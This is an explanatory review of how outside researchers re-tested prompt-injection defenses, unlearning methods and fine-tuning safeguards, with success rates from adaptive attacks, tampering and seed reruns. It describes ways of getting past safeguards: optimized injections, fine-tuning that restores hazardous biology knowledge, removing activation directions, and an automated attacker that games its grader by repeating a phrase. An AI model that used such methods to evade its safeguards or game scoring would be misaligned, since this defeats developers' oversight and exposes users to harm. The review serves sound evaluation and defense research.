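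MELON's contest results look less bad if we count attempts instead of scenarios. In the one scenario used for this comparison, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. An operator who can spot and block a persistent attacker might value that reduction. PromptGuard brought no such reduction on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 9.3% of submissions succeeded without it and 23.8% with it. The submissions came from both experts and beginners, and some people resubmitted the same text, so these rates are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do.

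### Why the original tests missed the attacks

Meta SecAlign's developers trained it on simple, fixed injections and then tested it on AgentDojo with other fixed injections. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested its defense against four existing attacks, none of them designed with MELON in mind. It reported an attack success rate of 0.32% on GPT-4o for a version combined with a prompting defense. The re-test used MELON alone on other models, so the two results can't be compared directly.

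Some authors did run an optimizing attack, usually a generic one called GCG, which uses the gradient to swap words in and out. GCG is a weak test for agents. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared it with a search in which a language model rewrites the injection. Against a small open-weight model, the search succeeded about 45% of the time and GCG about 24%. When they replaced GCG's gradient with random choices, it did about as well. Surviving GCG is therefore much weaker evidence of a language model's robustness than surviving a gradient attack is of an image classifier's.

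*SecAlign* (2024) claimed strong security "even against optimization-based attacks". Jia and colleagues later adapted GCG to the defense and succeeded 88% of the time on one benchmark and 46% on another. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects these and similar results.

Tests that allow the attacker only a few attempts can also miss weaknesses. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A paper that reported only the single-attempt rate would make the model look nearly safe.

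### Graders that attackers can fool

An automated attacker improves whatever score it receives, even if the score is a poor measure of success. Against StruQ, Nasr and colleagues' attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. This revealed little about the defense, because repetition makes language models in general more likely to print a phrase again. The researchers checked results by hand to catch such tricks, along with text that a model acting as judge would wrongly count as a successful attack.

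AgentDojo is less exposed to this problem because ordinary program code checks whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. That check still failed sometimes during the contest, and human judges had to settle appeals.

To test how accurate a model is as a grader, Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score attacks during the search and compared its scores with AgentDojo's own checks. The grader caught every successful attack but also marked many failed ones as successful. Of the attacks it marked as successful against the small open-weight model, 52.3% had worked. For GPT-5, the figure was only 29.4%.

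The grader's overall accuracy on GPT-5 was still 85.9%, because most attacks failed and it usually recognized the failures. Using it to count successes would nevertheless have overstated the number of successful attacks more than threefold, so a re-test that relies on a model's verdicts needs as much scrutiny as the defense paper it disputes. Hofer and colleagues used the grader only to guide the search and took their results from AgentDojo's checks.

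### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues say their success rates can't be used to rank the defenses. Making StruQ print a phrase is a different task from getting a harmful answer out of Circuit Breakers or making an agent send an email, so a 100% success rate on one test doesn't show a weaker defense than 96% on another. The rows of the table are somewhat easier to compare because they share a benchmark and a set of models.

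The search attacker also had access to the agent's output and, when it faced a filter, the filter's confidence score. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox sees neither. Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter what the agent retrieves but can't see the model's inputs or outputs, so the re-test of MELON went beyond their threat model and is weaker evidence against their exact claim. But an attacker can often build a copy of the agent from a published defense and a public model, and practice on that.

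Many successful searches needed far fewer than the 800 queries allowed. Against Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defense, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. Against GPT-5 Mini with MELON, it took 110. These medians exclude failed searches.

Several of the study's authors work for companies whose products it tested. Google DeepMind employees helped report a 90% success rate against Google's filter, which they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini did best of the tested models. One of the lead authors works at OpenAI, but a Google DeepMind researcher ran those search experiments. The re-test of Prompt Sandwiching was less independent than the others because one of the lead authors had written the guide to that defense.

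A more serious question is why the study left out systems that set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. These include CaMeL, which five of the study's authors had helped design. They explain that injected text can't change a plan that already exists, so their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and that such systems suit only some tasks. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the twelve breaks are no evidence against that kind of design.

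### Replies and later tests

Meta SecAlign's developers have accepted the main criticism. The current version of *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) still reports a 1.9% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but it also reports 47.1% for GCG, a search attack, on another benchmark. It lists GCG among the attacks that still work against the model, and the developers write that prompt injection "is not solved". They still defend the method as an improvement, with some reason, since GCG succeeded 98.1% of the time against the same model without the defense.

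Other authors now include adaptive attacks in their own papers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) first measures how much worse existing defenses do against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones, then proposes a new defense. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker against each defended model. Its method beat a rival on four of five models, but neither method withstood the attacks on one of those four, Gemma-4-E4B-it.

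An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *RAISED* (2026) tested the defense of the same name with a published attack that learns from its successes, but in most configurations the attack had no successes to learn from. The paper limits its claim to fixed attacks and does not count these runs as evidence of robustness, although a less careful paper could have reported them as a success rate of zero.

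Some defenses have passed re-tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine systems with different defenses. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, which leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such code works well when a program can recognize what it must block, like a stored password, but harmful advice has no fixed form to check for.

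Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a list of permitted ones. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% when the researchers tailored the attack to it. The tailored attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the untailored one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising its instructions also made the agent less likely to follow them. They used one handwritten attack design on one small model, and in a third of the task groups even the undefended agent never fell for an attack. Their company also builds security tools on the same principle. The test doesn't establish that Progent would withstand a determined attacker.

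In November 2026, Google DeepMind tested newer models against a stronger attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work on each injection, sharing notes and their best attempts. The agents tried to get the target model to make a harmless but irrelevant tool call, which tests whether it follows planted instructions, separately from whether it recognizes harm. The researchers switched off Google's protections outside the model.

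Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models ran the attack with 150 queries. When Argon was the attacker, it resisted in 87, and in only 66 when the attack used 320 queries. If the researchers had used only the weaker attackers, they would have reported a perfect score for Argon. Several open-weight models, including Kimi K3, resisted in just one of the 100 scenarios.

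Human attackers no longer have the advantage over automated attacks that they had in the 2025 contest. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks collected from a more recent public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against the latest Gemini models, while their own automated attacker still finds attacks that work.

They also had trouble comparing their attacker with earlier ones, because most researchers withhold their attack code or attacker models for fear of misuse. The only adaptive attacker they could reproduce broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against an older Gemini model with Google's outside protections on, while their own broke 6 with 25 queries per scenario. A defense author who wants to run a strong adaptive test will usually have to build the attacker.

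## Re-tests of unlearning methods

Unlearning aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, whereas jailbreak defenses try to stop the model from using it. Li and colleagues wrote on the WMDP website that unlearning methods remove this knowledge "from the model altogether", and that after they applied their own method, "even jailbreaking fails to elicit hazardous information".

Outside researchers tested this claim and similar ones in studies from 2024 and early 2025. They mostly found that the methods made the knowledge harder to reach but left it in the weights.

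### How RMU works

Li and colleagues developed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an earlier form of which they released as CUT. RMU changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. On hazardous text, training pushes the activations at one layer toward a fixed random direction and makes them unusually large. The later layers then receive noise and can't produce a sensible answer. Training also keeps that layer's activations on harmless text close to those of the original model.

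RMU minimizes the average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text plus α times the average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over harmless text. Here h(t) is the activation for token t (a word or piece of a word) in the model being changed, and h₀(t) is the activation for the same token in the original model. The vector u is random, has length one, and is chosen once at the start, and the number c sets the length of the target vector c·u. A larger α preserves more of the model's general ability but weakens the unlearning.

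For biology, the hazardous text consists of research papers that WMDP's writers used to prepare questions, and the harmless text comes from Wikipedia. The model doesn't train on the questions. Li and colleagues found they needed to change only the chosen layer and the two before it, so most of the network keeps its original weights.

### What RMU's authors tested and disclosed

RMU lowered the biology score of Yi-34B, a larger open-weight model than Zephyr-7B, from 75.3% to 30.7%, and its general exam score by only 2 points. Results for a third model were similar. Li and colleagues also tested CUT on the 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public test also tracks more dangerous knowledge.

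There was less evidence on jailbreaks. Li and colleagues ran GCG, the word-swapping attack, on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. GCG broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. They call this a qualitative experiment. Two prompts and an attack not adapted to the defense are weak support for the website's general statement that jailbreaking fails.

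Li and colleagues designed the method for models that a company keeps on its own servers, and they acknowledged that it does not prevent relearning in open models. In their tests, further training on cybersecurity text restored the score on cybersecurity questions. They also reported that unlearning removed too much in some areas. Zephyr-7B's score on the general exam's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, no better than guessing.

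Later researchers who undid RMU by fine-tuning therefore confirmed a weakness that its authors had published. They also showed that the fine-tuning took little training, and that an attacker could get around RMU without changing any weights.

### Adaptive attacks on RMU

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the copy of Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers had treated and released, so a faulty reconstruction can't explain the results. For comparison, they trained one version of the model with NPO, an unlearning method that makes the model's old answers less likely, and another with ordinary refusal training on the same topics. The table gives scores on WMDP's biology questions.

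| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| After treatment | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Selected directions removed from activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Selected weights removed | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adapted jailbreak | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to bring RMU's score within 3 points of the original, and it lowered the score on the general exam by less than 2 points. The examples were "unrelated" only in the sense that they contained none of the hazardous material. They came from the text that WMDP's makers had set aside as safe to keep, which for biology means papers on general topics in the field.

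The jailbreak in the last row is a modified GCG. RMU's noise disrupts the gradient that the standard version follows, much as some image defenses had done. Łucki and colleagues redesigned the attack to keep the model from detecting the hazardous topic, so the noise never started. The same added text worked across many questions, but it restored multiple-choice answers better than conversation. The model's written-out answers were often wrong and overconfident, so 53.9% overstates how much help an attacker would get from the prompt alone.

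One of RMU's original results held up. The WMDP paper had reported that probes failed to recover the knowledge from the model's activations. Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from the activations of each layer, and accuracy was only 31.8% even at the best layer. The knowledge was still in the weights, although it could not be read from the activations by either method.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024) had already suspected that RMU's changes were superficial. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, they proposed removing a single direction from all layers, which raised the score to 54.2% in Łucki and colleagues' tests. NPO resisted most attacks better than RMU, but it lowered the general exam score from 58.1% to 52.1%. After fine-tuning, the RMU model recovered further than the refusal-trained model, although unlearning was meant to be the stronger protection.

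### A metric that matched the training

Another re-test found a flaw in the original measurement. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a version of Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books by training it on text in which generic words replaced the series' names and terms. Asked to name Harry's two best friends, the treated model answered "a talking cat and a dragon". Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 rate how much knowledge of the books the model's completions showed, and this "Familiarity" score was 77% lower than the original model's.

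*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader set of tests on the same model. Some results supported the original claim. The model's Familiarity score stayed well below the original model's when the researchers translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, and two jailbreak prompts raised it only modestly.

But when Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions about the books, the treated model did about as well as the original on two-option questions and slightly better on short-answer ones. Linear probes recovered the answers to easy questions from its activations as accurately as from the original's.

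The training taught the model to avoid the vocabulary of the series, which a high Familiarity score required. A model that retained the plot but no longer tended to use the names would therefore score low. The trivia test, which needed no new attack, tested the same knowledge in a form that the training had not targeted.

Lynch and colleagues also found that the model had become less familiar with English mythology and with the production of the Harry Potter films. Eldan and Russinovich's first evaluation had missed these losses and found little damage to the model's general knowledge.

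### Telling retrieval from new learning

One objection to fine-tuning results is that the attacker may have taught the model the material again. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, and its Familiarity returned almost to the original level, but those sentences may contain some of the answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, noting that a reader of those books could say who Harry's friends are.

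If a developer claims that a model is hard to tamper with, being able to teach it the material again with little effort is a real weakness. But only retrieving knowledge still in the model counts against a claim that the knowledge is gone, since even a model that had never seen the material could learn it from a textbook.

Łucki and colleagues' direction-removal attack avoids the problem because it adds no training text and changes no weights. It restored RMU's full score by removing one direction per layer from the activations as the model ran. That change can't supply the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so the model must have retained them.

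Hu and colleagues also used fine-tuning, but on text that lacked the answers. In one test, they made a model forget Harry Potter material, then retrained it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. The model began to give Hermione's name again. This worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but was harder after more unlearning. They ran a similar test with invented authors, retraining the model on questions about one book and asking for the title of another. In both tests, they checked that the retraining text alone was not enough to work out the missing words.

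A smaller experiment suggests why this happens. Hu and colleagues had a model memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They retrained it on passages that ended with "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The pair then appeared in every test completion if the original lists had contained it seven times, in 23% if they had contained it three times, and in none if they had contained it once. The unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them, so retraining on one name also brought back the other.

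Hu and colleagues also tested hazardous knowledge. They retrained unlearned models on general background paragraphs based on public articles, after checking that the text contained no direct answer to any test question. For a model treated with gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at predicting the hazardous text, the average rating of its answers rose from 1.27 to 6.2 out of 10. This evidence is weaker than the Hermione test because another language model gave the ratings, and general facts about influenza might help a model write something that sounds relevant. For a model treated with RMU, they could restore its multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences.

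### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearning methods remove knowledge or only hide it. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If an unlearning method removed this fact, the final weights would be the same, apart from random variation in training, as if the true answer had been 1949. The mutual information between the weights and the answer would be zero, so inspecting the weights could not help anyone choose between the two years.

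Nobody can directly measure whether a large network still contains facts it was trained to unlearn, so Deeb and Roger proposed a test that approximates this. They make the model unlearn a set of facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of a treaty and an unrelated earthquake. Then they split the facts at random into two groups, retrain the model on the first and test it on the second. If the facts were gone, the model would have to guess at the second group, so if it recovers them instead, the retraining must have undone a general suppression of such facts.

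Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events, questions from a general exam, and questions from a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on harmless text, and training on wrong answers. They required each unlearned model to keep at least 95% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to retain.

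They then computed a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original scored 80% and the unlearned model 72%, the rate would be 90%. For facts learned in the model's main training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Retraining recovered most of the forgotten dates even when Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until the model's accuracy on the material it should have kept fell to 25%.

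Two controls support the result. In the first, Deeb and Roger generated random names and birth years, which no model could have learned beforehand. They retrained an ordinary model on some of these birth years and tested it on the others. It got at most 31.2% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so retraining on some of the facts did little to teach it the rest.

In the second, they created a model that was certain to still contain the facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then hid them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back up to 83%, which shows that the test can find hidden facts.

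The main exception involved birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught a model through fine-tuning before applying the unlearning methods. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. That is not far above guessing, so those two methods may have removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short round of fine-tuning are stored less deeply and are easier to erase. Many unlearning benchmarks also use invented facts added by fine-tuning, so they may overstate how well the methods remove knowledge from the main training.

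Two of the three unlearning methods did best on the birthdays, which also provide the cleanest control. For RMU, the evidence of hidden knowledge is strong on every data set. For the other two, it depends on the assumption that learning some of the dates or exam answers doesn't help a model work out the rest. This is plausible, but Deeb and Roger ran a direct test only on the birthdays.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that failing to recover the facts wouldn't prove they were gone. A method might hide each fact in a separate part of the network, so that retrieving one doesn't help retrieve the rest. The test also works only for facts that reveal nothing about one another. A skill such as writing code can't be divided into independent pieces like that, so the test can't show whether a model has forgotten it.

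### Tampering attacks on 65 unlearned models

Che, Casper and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They saved eight versions of the model from each method, at different points in training, and added one released by another team, for 65 in total. They tested each version with five attacks through the prompt and six that changed its weights or activations.

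The table shows the most successful attack of each kind on six of the methods. The last column shows ratings of the model's ordinary conversation before any attack. All other scores are for WMDP's biology questions.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
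| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Representation rerouting, the technique behind Circuit Breakers, had the best overall result before tampering. Che and colleagues scored each method by taking its drop on WMDP, subtracting any loss of general ability, and dividing by the largest drop possible without going below chance. A perfect score is 1, and representation rerouting scored 0.96. Prompt attacks raised its WMDP result by 2 points, but tampering raised it by 40. Anyone who tested only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was almost entirely gone.

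The prompt results are also only lower bounds, because Che and colleagues used existing attacks and did not redesign them for each method. Their best prompt attack brought RMU to 34%, while Łucki and colleagues' adapted attack had reached 53.9% on a different model. The difference in models may explain some of that gap.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Every method that preserved the model's general ability lost more than 30 points of protection. The two remaining methods, RepNoise and TAR, were both designed to resist tampering. RepNoise reached 65% and TAR only 36%, though the TAR model could barely write fluent text.

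Some of the training text came from the biology papers behind the test questions, so new learning could explain part of the recovery. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because a single training step on just 64 excerpts raised the scores of six methods by more than 25 points, or about 300 more correct answers on a test of this size.

Che and colleagues trained nearly all the unlearned models themselves, and for each method they reported the version that scored best before any attack. A version chosen for its resistance to tampering might have held up better. Poor implementation is a less likely explanation for the weak results, at least for ELM and RepNoise, because the lead developers of both methods co-wrote the study.

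Tampering is also a useful test for models whose weights stay private. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack that most of the authors had not seen, and fine-tuning recovered at least as much as that attack on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gave a fairly cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might recover, though the estimate was sometimes too low.

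### Newer methods and tests

Researchers have kept proposing unlearning methods, and some now test their own against relearning attacks. *Distance Is Not Enough* (August 2026) introduces a method called FRP and tests it by retraining on the forgotten text, on text the model was supposed to keep, and on a mixture of both. The mixture recovered the most from every method, but it recovered less from FRP than from the others. FRP also did best when the researchers varied the strength and length of the attack, but its lead was less consistent when they retrained on either kind of text alone.

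This test is more demanding than the ones first used on RMU and the Harry Potter model, but the authors still ran it themselves. Retraining on the forgotten text can also teach the model that text again, so the test measures resistance to relearning better than it measures whether the information is gone.

*Distance Is Not Enough* also reports that attackers recover far less with indirect substitutes for the forgotten text than with the text itself, whereas Łucki and colleagues needed only ten examples of safe text to undo RMU. The two results don't contradict each other, because the methods, the forgotten material and the metrics differ. But some of the unlearned models in the 2026 paper appeared robust when the attacker had only text meant to be kept, even though an attacker who also had the forgotten text could recover most of what they had forgotten.

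*Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) tests four unlearning methods, including Eldan and Russinovich's, with an automated search for prompts. It counts a leak whenever a prompt draws out at least one correct reference to the series. This criterion is lenient, since a single familiar name doesn't show that the model has retained the plot.

*K-Bench* (September 2026) evaluates thirteen unlearning methods in models that act as agents. It criticizes work on methods that change the weights for relying on question-and-answer tests alone to measure what the model still knows. Several of the thirteen methods alter the input, activations or output while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged. These methods preserve general ability but can't protect an open-weight model.

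## Reruns of the authors' own code and models

When outsiders break a defense with their own attack, the defense's authors can object that the outsiders rebuilt it badly, assumed a different attacker or scored the results differently. A rerun leaves less room for these objections because the outsiders keep the authors' released model, attack code, data and scoring, and change only one thing. If the result is then very different, that change is the likely cause.

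### One line of test code

Sabre, an image defense, was accepted at the security conference IEEE S&P, but its robust accuracy fell to 0% after Carlini corrected one line of its authors' test code. Carlini (2024) describes the error and the authors' response in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*.

The paper's published results already included an impossible figure, more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change each pixel by up to half the range from black to white. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same uniform gray. There are ten digits, so a classifier shown only gray can be right at most about one time in ten.

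The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%). The authors explained that their defense removes noise from the images. Carlini replied that leaving the images unchanged would then have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

If a step of a defense has no useful gradient, attackers approximate the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did for thermometer encoding. The faulty line in Sabre's test code used an approximation where it should have used the real gradient, and Carlini's correction removed the approximation.

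The authors said the code they had released was incomplete and published a new version. It rounded the pixel values, a step the paper had not described. This time the test code lacked a necessary approximation, and Carlini broke the defense again by changing one line. The authors then said this version was incomplete too. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks and asked the conference's program chairs for help, but had received no further code when the post appeared in early May 2024. Later that month the authors sent a version with about 300 changed lines, which Carlini broke by disabling one line.

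The authors had said they left the extra component out of the paper because it wasn't fundamental to the method. Carlini answered that if the defense works only with the component, the paper should have described it, and if the component isn't needed, adding it can't make the defense work. The post gives only Carlini's side, but it includes the first two code changes, so anyone with the authors' code can check them.

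Sabre's authors changed the defense after each attack. Each successful attack was therefore on a version they no longer stood by, and the published accuracy did not apply to any of the later versions.

### Indicators of a failed attack

Carlini recognized the problem from long experience with such defenses. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) tried to automate this kind of check in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They proposed six measurements that a program can take from a gradient attack, so that authors can notice a broken attack before they publish.

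Two of the six detect gradients that are missing or that change too erratically around the image to give a useful direction. A third detects attacks that stop while they are still making progress. A fourth detects attacks that find an image that fools the classifier, but keep going and return a later image that doesn't. The fifth applies when testers build the attack on a substitute model, and detects images that fool the substitute but not the real target. The last detects attacks that fail even without a limit on pixel changes, a symptom Athalye and colleagues also list.

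Each indicator has a corresponding fix, such as running the attack for longer or returning the best image found. Passing all six shows only that the attack ran properly, and a better-designed attack might still succeed.

Fine-tuning is also a gradient search, but it changes a model's weights instead of an image's pixels. It can fail for similar reasons, and a failed run can again make a defense look strong.

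### How RepNoise and TAR work

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the tests of two defenses against fine-tuning, RepNoise and TAR. They chose these two because both papers specified a threat model and what would count as a failure. They attacked the original authors' released models, mostly with attacks that the original papers claimed the defenses could withstand.

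Rosati and colleagues introduced RepNoise (Representation Noising) in 2024 to stop an attacker from fine-tuning a chatbot to answer harmful questions. RepNoise minimizes R − αF + βN. R is the model's error in predicting ordinary text, and F is its error on harmful questions and answers, so training keeps R low and raises F. N measures how far the model's activations on the harmful material are from random noise. α and β set the weights of F and N. The method is meant to remove the harmful information at every layer, so that fine-tuning has little to recover.

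Rosati and colleagues reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that fine-tuning with a high learning rate, which makes each update to the weights larger, could break the defense.

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) targets hazardous knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct in two stages. The first is an unlearning method similar to RMU but acting on every layer. Alone, this stage lowers the WMDP biology score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raise it back to 61.6% on average.

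The second stage resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers, except that the simulated attack is a short fine-tuning run instead of a change to the pixels. The designers fine-tune the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measure how confidently it then predicts hazardous text that was not in the fine-tuning data. They adjust the original weights so that the same attack would leave the model less confident, and repeat the whole process 750 times.

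TAR chooses weights θ to minimize λ₁ times the average of L(a(θ)) over simulated attacks a, plus λ₂·R(θ). Here a(θ) is the model after the attack, and L is lowest when that model gives every possible next token equal probability. The R(θ) term keeps the unattacked model's behavior on harmless text close to what it was. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 attack steps would take too much computing, so the designers treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and apply the correction calculated for the attacked model to the original.

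They chose L, a measure based on confidence, after an alternative failed. When they trained the model simply to maximize the attacker's error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack but soon fell again. With L, the simulated attacks made no progress at any step.

The first version of the TAR paper claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Tamirisa and colleagues tested the safeguard with 28 attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. The average WMDP biology score after these attacks was 31.3% for TAR, compared with 57.7% for RMU and 70.5% for the model with no defense.

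### Five runs instead of one

During fine-tuning, the training program normally shuffles the examples randomly, and a number called the seed determines the order. Different seeds can produce different models even if everything else is the same.

RepNoise's test code did not shuffle the examples and had the model always choose its most likely next word, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. They kept the released model, the original code and settings, both data sets and the classifier that rates answers for harm. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left RepNoise's model almost as harmful as the same model without the defense. With shuffling off, they reproduced the published results.

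They also reran three attacks from the TAR paper, each of 1,000 steps, five times each. Before the attacks, the TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, the same as guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks did not raise the score and that the third raised it to about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of each attack raised it above 60%.

The published figures for both defenses fell within the range of the five runs. Nothing suggests that either group of authors misreported its results. Each group published one result from a process whose results vary widely.

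In an MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) found the same instability in separate tests of TAR. The same attack succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others, although TAR still did better than no safeguard.

TAR's code was supposed to shuffle the examples, but the standard software it relied on replaced the user's seed with a default one. Tamirisa and colleagues confirm this in the final version of their paper. They also report that the test attacks used data orders that had already appeared in the simulated attacks the model was trained against. The variation appeared once they corrected the fault.

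### What one failed run hides

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each run with a new seed, and the runs are independent. One run fails with probability 1 − p, so k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k.

If an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding on each run, a researcher who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and can then truthfully report that the defense withstood it. An attacker's chance of failing every time is only about 17% in five tries (0.7⁵) and below 3% in ten. On average, the attacker needs slightly more than three runs (1/0.3) to get one success.

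The last column of the table shows that a few failures rule out only high values of p. It gives the highest p at which k failures in a row would still happen at least 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^k = 0.05.

| Runs, all of them failures | Chance of this if p = 0.3 | Highest p not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 34% | 63% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 14% |

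One reported failure is therefore compatible with an attack that works 95% of the time. A researcher would need 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the attack's success rate below 5%. The 0.3 is only an example, and five runs per attack are too few to estimate p precisely for RepNoise or TAR.

If one run of the attack always breaks an undefended model but breaks a defended one only 30% of the time, the defense roughly triples the attacker's average computing bill. That is a real cost, but far smaller than "withstood the attack" suggests. The attacker can tell which run succeeded by giving each resulting model a public test such as WMDP.

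An average over runs hides the worst case, just as an average over attacks does. Suppose the score is 25% after a failed run and 65% after a successful one. If the probability of success, p, is 0.3, the average is 37%, which makes the defense look only slightly weakened. But an attacker would keep the model that scores 65%. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the defense's worst result over several seeds.

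They make a similar objection to how the first TAR paper averaged the results of its 28 attacks. For biology, 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data set with different settings. Only two used low-rank fine-tuning, a common method that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Both got past TAR. If two attacks restored the full 70.5% and the other 26 left the score at 25%, the average would be 28.3%, and a reader who saw only that figure would think the defense had held.

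### A standard trainer and other settings

The RepNoise and TAR teams had each written their own code for the fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used public fine-tuning library. Against RepNoise, the attacks became more consistent and left the model as harmful as the undefended one. Against TAR, they also tended to be more successful and varied less from run to run.

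One likely reason in RepNoise's case is an error in the original attack program. Fine-tuning on questions and answers should train the model to produce only the answers. The original program also trained it to predict the questions and the filler that makes all examples the same length, so part of the training was no help to an attacker.

This comparison is less controlled than the one with shuffled data because Qi and colleagues changed several things at once. They used a different library, corrected the training error, and added some randomness to the model's word choice during testing. The result shows that a competent ordinary attack breaks RepNoise, but not how much each change contributed.

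They also found that 75.3% of the items in RepNoise's test set appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. The overlap could have biased the result either way, since both the defense and the attack used test items in training. They kept the authors' data, including its faults, for their main experiments to stay close to the original test.

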